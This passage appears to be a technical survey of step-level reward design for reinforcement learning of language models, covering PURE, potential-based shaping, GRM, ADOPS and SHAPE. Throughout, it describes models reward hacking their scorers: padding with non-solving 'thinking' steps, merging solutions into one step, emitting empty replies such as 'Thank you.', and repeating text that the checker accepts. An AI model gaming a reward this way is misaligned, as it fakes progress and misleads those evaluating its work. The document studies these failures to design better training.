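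The account is short and includes no scores, so it doesn't show whether the models exploited the rewards or failed to learn. Errors by a learned scorer can't explain every failure, because the rules checked values against known answers. One possible reason is that the price puzzles contain equations irrelevant to the question. A rule that rewards correct intermediate values may also reward calculating the price of an irrelevant dish.

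The models may also have needed examples of success more than they needed credit for individual steps. With ordinary GRPO, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right half the time. Liu and colleagues added a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, so that every group contained at least one success. This raised accuracy on the price puzzles from 50% to 99% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, to 66% for the largest and to 61% for the smallest. They also found that a plausible step reward for the equations had to be quite different from one for the logic puzzles, so each new kind of task would need its own design.

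## Sum or minimum: the PURE experiments

Clip and Delta keep the sum of step scores but limit how much padding can add to it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with a PRM. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, so a solution is worth only as much as its worst step.

They took the idea from the use of PRMs to choose among finished solutions, where people usually rate each solution by its lowest step score or the product of its step scores. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in a blog post on the same work, prefer the minimum because a product doesn't work with negative scores, which their PRM can give, and because the product shrinks toward zero as a solution gets longer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, later avoided both problems by training a scorer to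 give step probabilities whose product estimates the chance of a correct answer.

### The return and the transform

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the PRM's scores for the steps of a solution, and let step $w$ have the lowest. Training aims to maximize the expected value of $\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$, and PURE gives step $t$ the return

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w,\\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

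Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, because it helped lead there. Later steps get nothing.

Training software already adds up rewards, so PURE leaves that code alone and changes the scores before they go in:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/\tau)}\; r_i.$$

The fractions add up to 1, and the steps with the lowest scores get the largest fractions. In the limit as the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, all the weight falls on the worst step, and the sum of $r_i^{*}$ from step $t$ onward equals $G_t$. Cheng and colleagues trained with $\tau = 0.1$.

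However long the solution is, its total can't exceed its best step score, so padding can't keep raising it.

### One solution under both rules

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps are "thinking" and the other six try to solve the problem. The table gives each step's credit before any baseline. The paper uses $\tau = 1$ for this example, and the last column applies the training value, $\tau = 0.1$, to the same scores.

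| Step | PRM score | Sum | Minimum, τ = 1 | Minimum, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
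| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, even steps 4 and 6, which the PRM rated as sound. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model learns to think without solving. The minimum makes every step less likely, and at $\tau = 1$ it penalizes step 5, the first error, most. At the temperature Cheng and colleagues used for training, the thinking steps get the same −0.66 as the error.

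Credits without a baseline don't show which behavior training favors, though. That depends on how the response scores compared with others the model could have given. If the model had stopped after the third step, the sum would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and the minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. Both favor stopping before solving, but the minimum does so much more strongly. The minimum also removes the incentive to keep thinking: a fourth thinking step with a score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum and nothing to the minimum. A model can therefore exploit the sum by adding steps that score well, and the minimum by leaving out steps that might score badly.

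### Paying for a new low

PURE's return also isn't quite the right one for its own objective. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe for objectives that aren't sums: pay each step the change it makes to the objective so far. For a minimum, the first step earns its own score, and each later step earns

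$$\min(0,\; r_t - m_{t-1}),$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the lowest score before step $t$. A step costs something only if it sets a new low. In the nine-step solution, step 2 costs 0.22, step 5 costs 1.28 and step 7 costs 0.17, and the rest cost nothing. Adding up these rewards from step $t$ onward gives the final minimum less $m_{t-1}$. Since $m_{t-1}$ depends only on the prefix, it is a valid baseline, and the credit is right on average.

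When a step sets a new lowest score, PURE rewards it with that score instead of the drop from the previous low. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5 and one step remains. If that step scores 0.9, the lowest score stays at 0.5 and the step gets 0. If it scores 0.3, it becomes the worst step and gets +0.3. The weaker step therefore gets more reward, although it lowers the value of the solution. A baseline can't correct this, because both choices start from the same prefix. If the weaker step scores below zero, it correctly gets less than the stronger one, so the error affects only doubtful steps with positive scores. With a PRM that outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, the error could affect any step after the first.

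### What training achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the human labels that OpenAI had collected. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight solutions per problem. They compared three rewards: checked answers alone, step scores alone, and step scores for every problem plus checked answers for a random tenth of the problems.

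Training with the sum collapsed at about update 25, with or without checked answers. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. With the minimum, training on step scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached a given accuracy in about 30% as many updates as training on checked answers. At about update 270, the step-based reward jumped and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. This eventually happened in all the PURE experiments that used step scores alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training with the minimum stable for the full 500 updates.

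These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Checked answers | Step scores, minimum | Step scores plus a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Each score comes from the best checkpoint saved during the run, so a model that later learned to exploit the PRM keeps its earlier score.

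The combined reward's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and checked answers scored 60%. That difference of nine problems accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between the two averages. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averages 46.0% and checked answers 45.3%. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points from the combination, very little of it from AMC23, so the benefit probably isn't an accident of one benchmark, though the scores have no error bars.

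*Logs of PURE*, the training records that Cheng and colleagues published, makes the case against the sum look weaker. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different numbers of checked answers. Trained with the minimum, the model averaged 48.3% with 80 answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. Trained with the sum and all 8,000 answers, it averaged 51.2%, and training was also stable. So adding up step scores didn't cause a collapse when every problem also had an outcome reward. Gao and colleagues did see a collapse in that situation, but their PRM never gave a negative score, so every filler step earned some reward.

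The sum also produces larger credits, up to 2.54 in the nine-step solution, compared with 0.66 for the minimum at the training temperature. As with GRPO-λ, larger credits make the updates larger and the penalty for drifting from the original model relatively weaker. Scaling the sum's credits down to the same size as the minimum's would show how much of the early collapse came from the summing rule and how much from the size of the credits.

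Varying the temperature doesn't show whether the minimum itself matters. Average accuracy was 42.8% both at $\tau = 0.01$, which gives almost an exact minimum, and at $\tau = 1$, which gives something far from a minimum. It was 45.6% at $\tau = 0.1$. The experiment supposedly used checked answers for a tenth of the problems, but on all five benchmarks its scores at $\tau = 0.1$ match those reported for step scores alone, so one of the two sets is probably mislabeled.

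### Three ways to exploit the scores

Cheng and colleagues sort the reward hacks they saw into three types. In the first, the model thinks without solving. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the Expression by Combining Constant Terms" but never calculated anything. They attribute this to the credit rule, because summing rewards widens the gap between steps that score well and steps that don't.

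However, the scorer has to give thinking higher scores, and that alone can be enough. Even without credit for later turns' scores, the film-editing agent that Zhao and colleagues trained often gathered evidence and then stopped before committing to a result.

In the second type, the model wrote its entire solution as one step. PURE treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. In one example, it wrote a page of geometry this way and got the wrong answer ($\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30).

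This hack came from the baseline. An early version subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from every step. Suppose all the solutions to a problem are worth 0.8 and the others have ten steps each, so the average is 0.08 per step. The first step of a ten-step solution then gets $0.8 - 10 \times 0.08 = 0$, a one-step solution gets $0.8 - 0.08 = +0.72$, and the first step of a 20-step solution gets −0.8. The total subtracted depends on how many steps remain, and a baseline must not depend on that. PURE now subtracts the same number from every token.

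The third type is an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." It was the most common type when the model trained on step scores alone, and such training always ended in these replies if it ran long enough. Cheng and colleagues trace it to the scoring model, which reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no mistake, and a solution might still follow it. They suggest that a scoring model that writes out its judgment could do better.

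Taking the minimum probably contributes as well. Suppose the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A flawless ten-step solution then has a 40% chance of containing at least one low score, and a 30-step solution has a 79% chance. An empty reply that reliably scores well avoids this risk. The sum doesn't favor short replies in this way, since ten steps scored at 0.9 give a reward of 9 and a single one gives 0.9. When Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM's lowest step score as the reward, their model also ended up writing a single empty sentence.

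### Rerunning the code

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits the minimum with suppressing reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues say only that it delays hacking when step scores are the only reward. In an independent test, reported in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code on the same three Qwen models with three random seeds each and found that the delay can be short.

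The PURE researchers trained one PRM on OpenAI's human labels. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to exploit the minimum-based reward in fewer than 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so after several hundred. Both ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this in any of the three models, and in one run of the smallest model the exploitation happened sooner than it did without those answers.

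For runs on step scores alone, Gadetsky and colleagues used twice Cheng and colleagues' learning rate, which may explain some of the speed. The learning rate can't explain why the checked answers failed to help, because both groups used the same rate in runs that included them. But the scorers differed, because Gadetsky and colleagues built theirs from a general 14-billion-parameter model instead of one specialized in mathematics.

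Both mathematics models finished training with no sign of hacking when they used a second PRM with different labels. This PRM had the same architecture and training solutions as the first but no human labels. It learned to pick the position that a language model found most plausible for the first error. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% with this PRM, compared with 43.2% when it trained on checked answers and 45.8% with the first PRM before hacking began.

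Qwen2.5-7B did learn to exploit the second PRM after about 100 updates, but in a milder way. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For a question about a parabola through two points, it wrote only that it would start by using the two points, and the PRM scored that step 0.98.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM by the ordinary method on labels that the second one had produced. This time Qwen2.5-7B put its complete solution into a single step. They conclude that the type of hack depends mainly on the pattern of the labels and less on how the PRM learned from them. The result also suggests that a model can learn to write one giant step even without a faulty baseline. If a solution's score is the score of its worst step, merging all the steps into one leaves only one chance of a low score.

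### Repetition that the checker accepted

Cheng and colleagues describe another failure that arose through the checked answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined reward with the step scores doubled. For the first 360 updates, training went well, and wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than correct ones. At update 361, some solutions with accepted answers hit the length limit or repeated themselves heavily. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

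The checker still gives full marks to a solution that states the right answer among pages of repetition. The PRM could have given such a solution a low score, but its training data contained no such text. Cheng and colleagues call these solutions "pseudo-positive" and attribute the collapse to them. A few may have a large effect because they are long. If every token counts equally in the update, one solution at the 8,192-token limit counts as much as ten of about 800 tokens.

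In the PURE experiments, scoring highly repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much. The measure detected exact repeats, and the model learned to repeat itself in different words. That explanation is reasonable, but the order of events also fits another. The model may already have been drifting toward repetition, in which case the accepted solutions were an early symptom. Sampling from the model just before the collapse and training it with all repetitive solutions removed by hand would help distinguish the two explanations.

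### What the minimum leaves out

The minimum gives the same value to a solution with one bad step and a solution with five equally bad steps. Errors after the worst step receive almost no penalty. In the nine-step example, steps 8 and 9 both have negative scores, but each gets a credit of only −0.01.

The minimum also gives no credit for recovering from an error. Suppose the model makes a slip that scores −0.6, corrects it two lines later and reaches the right answer. The whole solution still scores −0.6, the same as if the model had left the slip uncorrected. The steps that fixed the slip come after the worst step, so they get no credit. Using the exact rewards of Nägele and colleagues wouldn't help, because later steps can't raise the minimum. This is a serious weakness for long reasoning, where DeepSeek observed that models often revise what they wrote earlier.

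A sum could credit the repair if the PRM scored it highly. It might not, because Gadetsky and colleagues define their labels by the first error only, arguing that it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps. Checking answers does distinguish the two solutions, since only the repaired one gets the outcome reward, but in PURE's best-scoring runs only a tenth of the problems had checked answers.

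## Step rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged

Adding up step scores encourages padding, and taking their minimum encourages leaving out steps that might score badly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of step reward that has neither effect, because it can't change which policy is best. They wanted to explain a known problem with *shaping*, the practice of adding rewards for progress towards a goal. In a 1998 experiment, for example, an agent meant to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, collecting the progress reward repeatedly.

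### Rewards that cancel

Give every prefix $h$ a score $\Phi(h)$, its *potential*. For a solution with $K$ steps, let $h_1$ be the prompt, $h_{t+1}$ the text after step $t$, and $h_{K+1}$ the finished text. Potential-based shaping pays each step the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t).$$

Adding up these rewards, discounted like any others, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^{K}\,\Phi(h_{K+1}) - \Phi(h_1).$$

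The potentials in between cancel in pairs. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) uses this sum to work out when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks that end. The model can't influence $\Phi(h_1)$, which depends only on the prompt. It does influence $\Phi(h_{K+1})$, so that potential must be zero for every finished text. The total reward of every solution to a problem then falls by the same amount, $\Phi(h_1)$, and so does the average reward of every policy. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, which matters because a real model may never reach the best one.

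With $\gamma = 1$, the final potential can be any constant shared by all finished texts. With $\gamma < 1$, a nonzero constant would be multiplied by $\gamma^K$, which would favor some lengths over others. The $\gamma$ in the shaping reward also has to match the discount in the objective, or the terms don't cancel.

Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 1$ and a starting potential of 0, leaving these potentials in place instead of setting them to zero gives shaped totals of 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the ending with no reward.

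For text, when $\gamma = 1$, step rewards can change the best policy only through the final potential. A prefix contains everything written so far, so the sum of its step scores is a function of the prefix and can serve as a potential. The change in that potential at each step is the latest step's score. The plain sum that led Gao and colleagues' model to pad is therefore potential-based shaping with a nonzero final potential. Setting the final potential to zero would deduct all the accumulated step scores at the end, so the model would gain no net reward from padding.

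Rewarding each kind of progress only once is a weaker remedy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of action is preferred, because the bonus is never deducted.

### Paying the final reward in installments

If the prompt's potential is zero too, the total is $R$, and shaping only changes when the reward arrives. The best-known method of this kind is RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019 for tasks with delayed rewards. Its technique, called return redistribution, trains a network to predict the final score from what has happened so far, and rewards each action with the change it makes to the prediction. The last reward must also include any remaining prediction error to keep the total the same.

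*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to train a language model for conversations in which two people must agree on a plan. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether a colleague can attend a meeting, and no plan is right in both. After every turn, the model writes the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and a program checks it. A plan that fits its own version raises the potential by 0.25. Once the deciding fact is known, the potential changes by up to another 0.10, depending on whether the plan from the other version would fit as well.

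They give a three-turn example with a final reward of 1. The last row here adds up the rewards from each turn onward:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Potential after the turn | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Redistributed reward | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Sum of rewards still to come | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

### The equivalence with a baseline

The last row of the table is $1$ minus the potential before each turn. In general, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and a final potential of zero, the credit of step $t$ before any critic is

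$$R + \sum_{k \ge t} F_k = R - \Phi(h_t).$$

The potential of the current prefix acts as a baseline, so the expected gradient is the same as without shaping. A poor potential can still add a lot of noise. For example, if the potential is the sum of all step scores so far, then after 100 steps that each scored 0.9, the next step's credit is $R - 90$.

A critic $\hat V$ trained on the shaped rewards gives the temporal-difference error

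$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\big(\hat V + \Phi\big)(h_{t+1}) - \big(\hat V + \Phi\big)(h_t).$$

An unshaped method would compute this same error if its critic predicted $\hat V + \Phi$, so the two methods give the same GAE credit at every $\lambda$. Similarly, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state, shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial values.

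A perfect critic for the shaped rewards would predict $V - \Phi$. Adding $\Phi$ gives back $V$, so the shaping would not affect credit. With an imperfect critic and $\lambda$ below 1, shaping changes the credit, for better or worse. With no critic and $\lambda = 0$, a potential equal to the true value gives every step exactly its advantage. Errors in the potential enter the bias formula in the same way as errors in the critic.

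Training can therefore still reinforce padding even when the guarantee holds for the reward. Suppose a trainer gives every step its score as a reward and deducts the sum of these scores at the end, with $\lambda = 0.95$ per token. A padding step receives its score immediately, but a deduction hundreds of tokens later has almost no direct effect on its credit, so the critic has to learn to predict the deduction. Until it does, padding gets positive credit even though it adds nothing to the total reward.

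Kang and colleagues also use $\lambda = 0.95$, with a small critic trained on only 384 conversations, so their potentials probably do affect the credit. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 28.3% of 240 test tasks, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PPO and 20.4% before training. When they shuffled the paired credit among the turns, the model scored 26.3%. That is five fewer tasks than with the real credit, and each method had a single training run, so this is weak evidence that the timing of the credit matters. They matched the number of conversations across methods but not the total computation, which for their method included generating the tentative plans.

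Their loss also divides by the length of each conversation, as the original GRPO does with each solution. This can change the objective even when the step rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### When normalization pays for extra steps

Standardizing the step rewards separately from the outcome reward, as some versions of GRPO do, can also break the cancellation. Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5 and the solutions in a group average ten steps. Each solution's shaping rewards add up to −0.5, so the mean reward per step is −0.05. A filler step that leaves the potential unchanged earns 0 before standardization. Subtracting the mean raises its reward to +0.05, and dividing by a standard deviation of, say, 0.2 raises it to +0.25.

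Each filler step earns another 0.25, although the original shaping gave no reward for padding. As in PURE's early baseline, the amount subtracted depends on how many steps remain, but here the error favors more steps instead of fewer. Dividing all the shaping rewards by one fixed number would be harmless, because that only rescales the potential.

### Ranking 84,000 stored solutions

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) checked how often step rewards change which solution ranks first. They used about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from VersaPRM, a dataset that covers many subjects and labels every reasoning step +1 or −1. For each question, they added the step rewards to each solution's outcome reward and compared the totals. They did not train a language model on any of these rewards.

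They compared the plain sum and Delta with two corrected rewards. The first, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's mean step score $\bar f$ from each step score $f_t$:

$$f_t' = f_t - \bar f.$$

These rewards add up to zero, so the total is $R$. The second, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts the step rewards after the outcome is known. It raises a correct solution's step rewards to the highest level attainable and limits a wrong solution's step rewards so that its total stays just below a correct one's.

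The table shows the share of all stored solutions in each category:

| Step reward | Correct, ranked first | Correct, ranked lower | Wrong, ranked first | Wrong, ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the plain sum, about 30% of the solutions that ranked first were wrong. The 44.8% in the second column is less alarming than it looks because it includes correct solutions that lost to another correct solution with more good steps. Those losses change which solutions are best, but they don't reward a wrong answer.

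Delta puts more wrong solutions in first place than the plain sum does, partly because it produces many ties. Its step rewards add up to the first step's score, which here can only be +1 or −1. Delta does not meet the condition for safe shaping because this total depends on the first step, which the model writes, and so is not fixed by the prompt.

A wrong solution with a good first step gets a total of 1, while a correct one with a bad first step gets 0. But any correct solutions beaten by a first-place wrong one must be among the 0.6% that ranked lower. That group is small, so many of the first-place wrong solutions probably belong to questions for which the dataset has no correct solution. If step scores range from 0 to 1, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a wrong solution could at most tie with a correct one under Delta, provided the scores carry no more weight than a correct answer.

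The zeros for GRM follow from its definition, since its totals equal the outcome reward. ADOPS only guarantees that it ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, so a less accurate policy can still have a higher average total. Suppose the highest attainable step reward is 8, so every correct solution gets a total of 9. A policy that is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives up early with a total of 0 averages 8.1. A policy that is right only half the time, but otherwise writes long, plausible wrong solutions with a total of 8, averages 8.5.

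### Crediting steps after subtracting the mean

GRM's totals are safe, but PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. At $\lambda = 1$, before the critic's prediction is subtracted, that comes to

$$R + \sum_{k \ge t} (f_k - \bar f) = R - \sum_{k < t} f_k + (t-1)\,\bar f.$$

The sum of earlier scores is a valid baseline, but the last term isn't, because $\bar f$ depends on the current step and everything after it. This biases the credit toward steps that raise the solution's average score. The bias is zero at the first step and grows with each later step.

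Subtracting the solution's average step score from each step's score can bring back the incentive to pad. Suppose a solution has five steps with an average score of 0.4. If the model adds one final step scored at 0.4, that step's corrected reward is zero. If it adds 20 bland steps scored at 0.95, the average rises to 0.84 and each bland step earns 0.11. The first bland step is credited with the sum of all 20 rewards, +2.2, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. The first five steps lose 2.2 between them, so the solution's total is unchanged, but that loss falls on earlier steps and doesn't count against the bland ones.

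Ignoring earlier rewards is valid only if a step can't affect them, and subtracting the mean breaks that condition. One fix is to credit every step with the whole total. The step scores then cancel, so training is the same as with the outcome reward alone. Another fix is to give each step its raw score and deduct the sum of the scores at the end. At $\lambda = 1$, this gives a credit of $R - \sum_{k<t} f_k$, which is unbiased. In both cases, the step scores can't change the average gradient.

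### SHAPE: a deliberate preference for brevity

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, start from potential-based shaping and give up the guarantee on purpose, because the original objective doesn't discourage wordy reasoning. They cut each solution into 8 or 16 segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token. At each cut, the model has to answer almost immediately, in at most 16 tokens. The share of correct answers over several attempts is the potential. The credit of segment $k$ is

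$$A_k = R + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(h_{k+1}) - \Phi(h_k)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

The discount $\gamma_k$ falls linearly from 1 to a minimum of 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Ai and colleagues call this effect a "reasoning tax". When the potential does not change, the penalty is $(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(h_k)$, so it is largest for long segments written when the model could already answer correctly. They then adjust each token's share of the segment's credit according to how uncertain the model was about that token.

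Even with $\gamma_k = 1$, the usual guarantee wouldn't cover this credit, because each segment gets only its own change in potential, not later ones. This wouldn't matter if $\Phi$ were the true value, because the average credit would then be 1.3 times the advantage, apart from a baseline, and would point in the same direction. But $\Phi$ is the chance of answering correctly right away, which can differ a lot from the chance of success after more reasoning.

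Suppose a model can choose between a careful plan and a quick estimate. The plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the model has to answer immediately after it. The estimate leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, or 50% if the model has to answer immediately. Ignoring the length discount and the shared baseline, the plan gets $0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.83$ and the estimate gets $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. Training therefore favors the estimate, although it is less likely to succeed. If each step were also credited with all later changes in potential, and the final potential were zero, the difference in potential would cancel and training would favor the plan.

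Ai and colleagues prove a weaker property, which they call task consistency. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the segment rewards of any correct solution add up to more than those of any wrong one, because the total is at least $1 - \alpha$ for a correct solution and at most $\alpha$ for a wrong one. As with ADOPS, this ranks finished solutions but doesn't ensure that a more accurate policy gets a higher total reward on average.

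They also argue that the minimum discount must be above 0.875, because below that a segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 would get a negative shaping reward. They say this makes the collapse they saw at a minimum of 0.7 mathematically inevitable. But the sign of the reward doesn't determine what training favors. All possible next segments start from the same $\Phi(h_k)$, so that term is a baseline, and among segments of equal length the one that leads to a higher potential still gets more credit. A more likely cause of the collapse is that a lower minimum makes length count for more relative to progress. Their results fit this explanation better, since a minimum of 0.8, which is also below 0.875, lowered the 2024 AIME score by less than a point.

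SHAPE improved on GRPO for all three models tested. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO accuracy | SHAPE accuracy | GRPO tokens | SHAPE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

Measuring potentials at eight cuts instead of one raised training compute by only 17%, because the forced answers are short. The sampled continuations that Singh and colleagues tested took up most of their budget. SHAPE's estimates need less compute because they measure something easier, and the example of the careful plan shows how that can mislead.

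The length-dependent discount explains only part of the reduction in solution length. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the smallest model's 2024 AIME solutions still shrank from 8,772 tokens to 6,955, about 70% of SHAPE's full reduction. The potential itself may encourage brevity, since it rises as soon as the model can answer. Ai and colleagues didn't include a run with $\gamma_k = 1$ in their comparison of discounts, so it is unclear how much the deliberate change of objective contributed to accuracy or brevity.

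### Final scores, length limits and changing potentials

A proof of policy invariance is easy to misapply when the reward includes a score for the finished text. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge the quality of reasoning that leads to correct answers. Wrong answers get a reward of 0, and correct ones get $0.8 + 0.2\,q$, where $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1. They claim that this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, citing the theory of potential-based shaping.

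The proof uses changes in potential, but the actual reward keeps the quality score at the end. Correct solutions with higher quality scores therefore earn more than other correct solutions, so some policies that were best no longer are. The reward can also favor a less accurate policy. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.3 earns 0.774 on average, less than the 0.833 earned by one that is right 85% of the time with a score of 0.9.

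The change may still be worthwhile. Compared with training on checked answers alone, adding the quality score raised average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on both science and mathematics benchmarks for all three models. The score was meant to favor better reasoning among correct solutions, which it couldn't have done if the theorem applied.

An episode also ends when a solution reaches the token limit. Grześ notes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, even if the same state has a nonzero potential in an episode that continues. Software that resets the potential only when the model finishes its answer would fail to reset it for solutions cut off at the limit. If a scorer then gives a prefix 0.9 when the model's real chance of success is 0.5, the model would earn a reward of 0.9 for running into the limit and an average of 0.5 for answering, so it would learn not to finish.

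Potentials computed from the model's own attempts also change as the model trains. Grześ cites earlier work showing that changing potentials can be safe under fairly mild conditions. Within one solution, the terms cancel only if the potential at the end of each step equals the potential at the start of the next. A trainer can ensure this by storing one score per prefix and using it in both places.

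Changing the potential between updates shifts the total rewards of all solutions to a problem equally, so it does not change the ranking of policies. But a critic trained on the shaped rewards learns to predict $V - \Phi$, so its predictions become outdated whenever $\Phi$ changes. The outdated predictions only add noise at $\lambda = 1$, but at lower values they bias the credit until the critic learns the new target.

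## Step rewards learned from outcomes

Potential-based shaping works with any scores, but it needs a source for them. Human step labels are expensive, whereas a program can check final answers almost for free. Several methods therefore try to learn step rewards from outcomes. How well they can work depends on how much can be inferred about the steps from the final score.

### How much the final score reveals

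Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare learning from stored solutions with a reward for each step (process supervision) and learning from stored solutions with only the total reward (outcome supervision). They prove that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant behavior well enough.

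The proof converts outcome data into process data. It fits a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sum over each stored solution matches the known total as closely as possible, and then treats $\hat r$ as the real thing. For any policy $\pi$, the expected total under $\hat r$ is off by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of stored solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given state with how often the policy that wrote the data did, and is the largest such ratio. Simpler arguments use the ratio for whole solutions, which can be exponentially larger.

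The theorem rules out an exponential gap between outcome and process supervision, but the gap could still be large. The number of solutions needed for a fixed accuracy grows as $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could require 1,000 times as many solutions. For one algorithm, Jia and colleagues find that their bound is worse than the known bound for process supervision by a factor of $H^3$. They trace the difference to a single lemma and leave open how much of the difference is real.

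Coverage is a bigger problem for language models. A state in text generation is the whole text so far, so covering every state means covering every solution, as Jia and colleagues note when they discuss preference training. If the model that wrote the data has a 50% chance of making the right choice at each of 20 steps, and $\pi$ always makes it, then $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Process supervision has the same coefficient in its bound, so the comparison still holds, but a coefficient this large makes both guarantees too weak to be much use.

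The theorem also covers only the total reward across steps, so it doesn't establish how much each step contributed. A reward function that gives the outcome to the last step and 0 to every other step fits the data perfectly. Outcome data can therefore be enough to find a good policy without showing which steps were good.

### Changes in value instead of values

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$, however good or bad, can replace the outcome reward entirely as a step reward without changing which policy is best. In text generation, the advantage of a step is the change it makes in $\mu$'s chance of success, so the sum of the step rewards telescopes to $R - V^\mu(x)$. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

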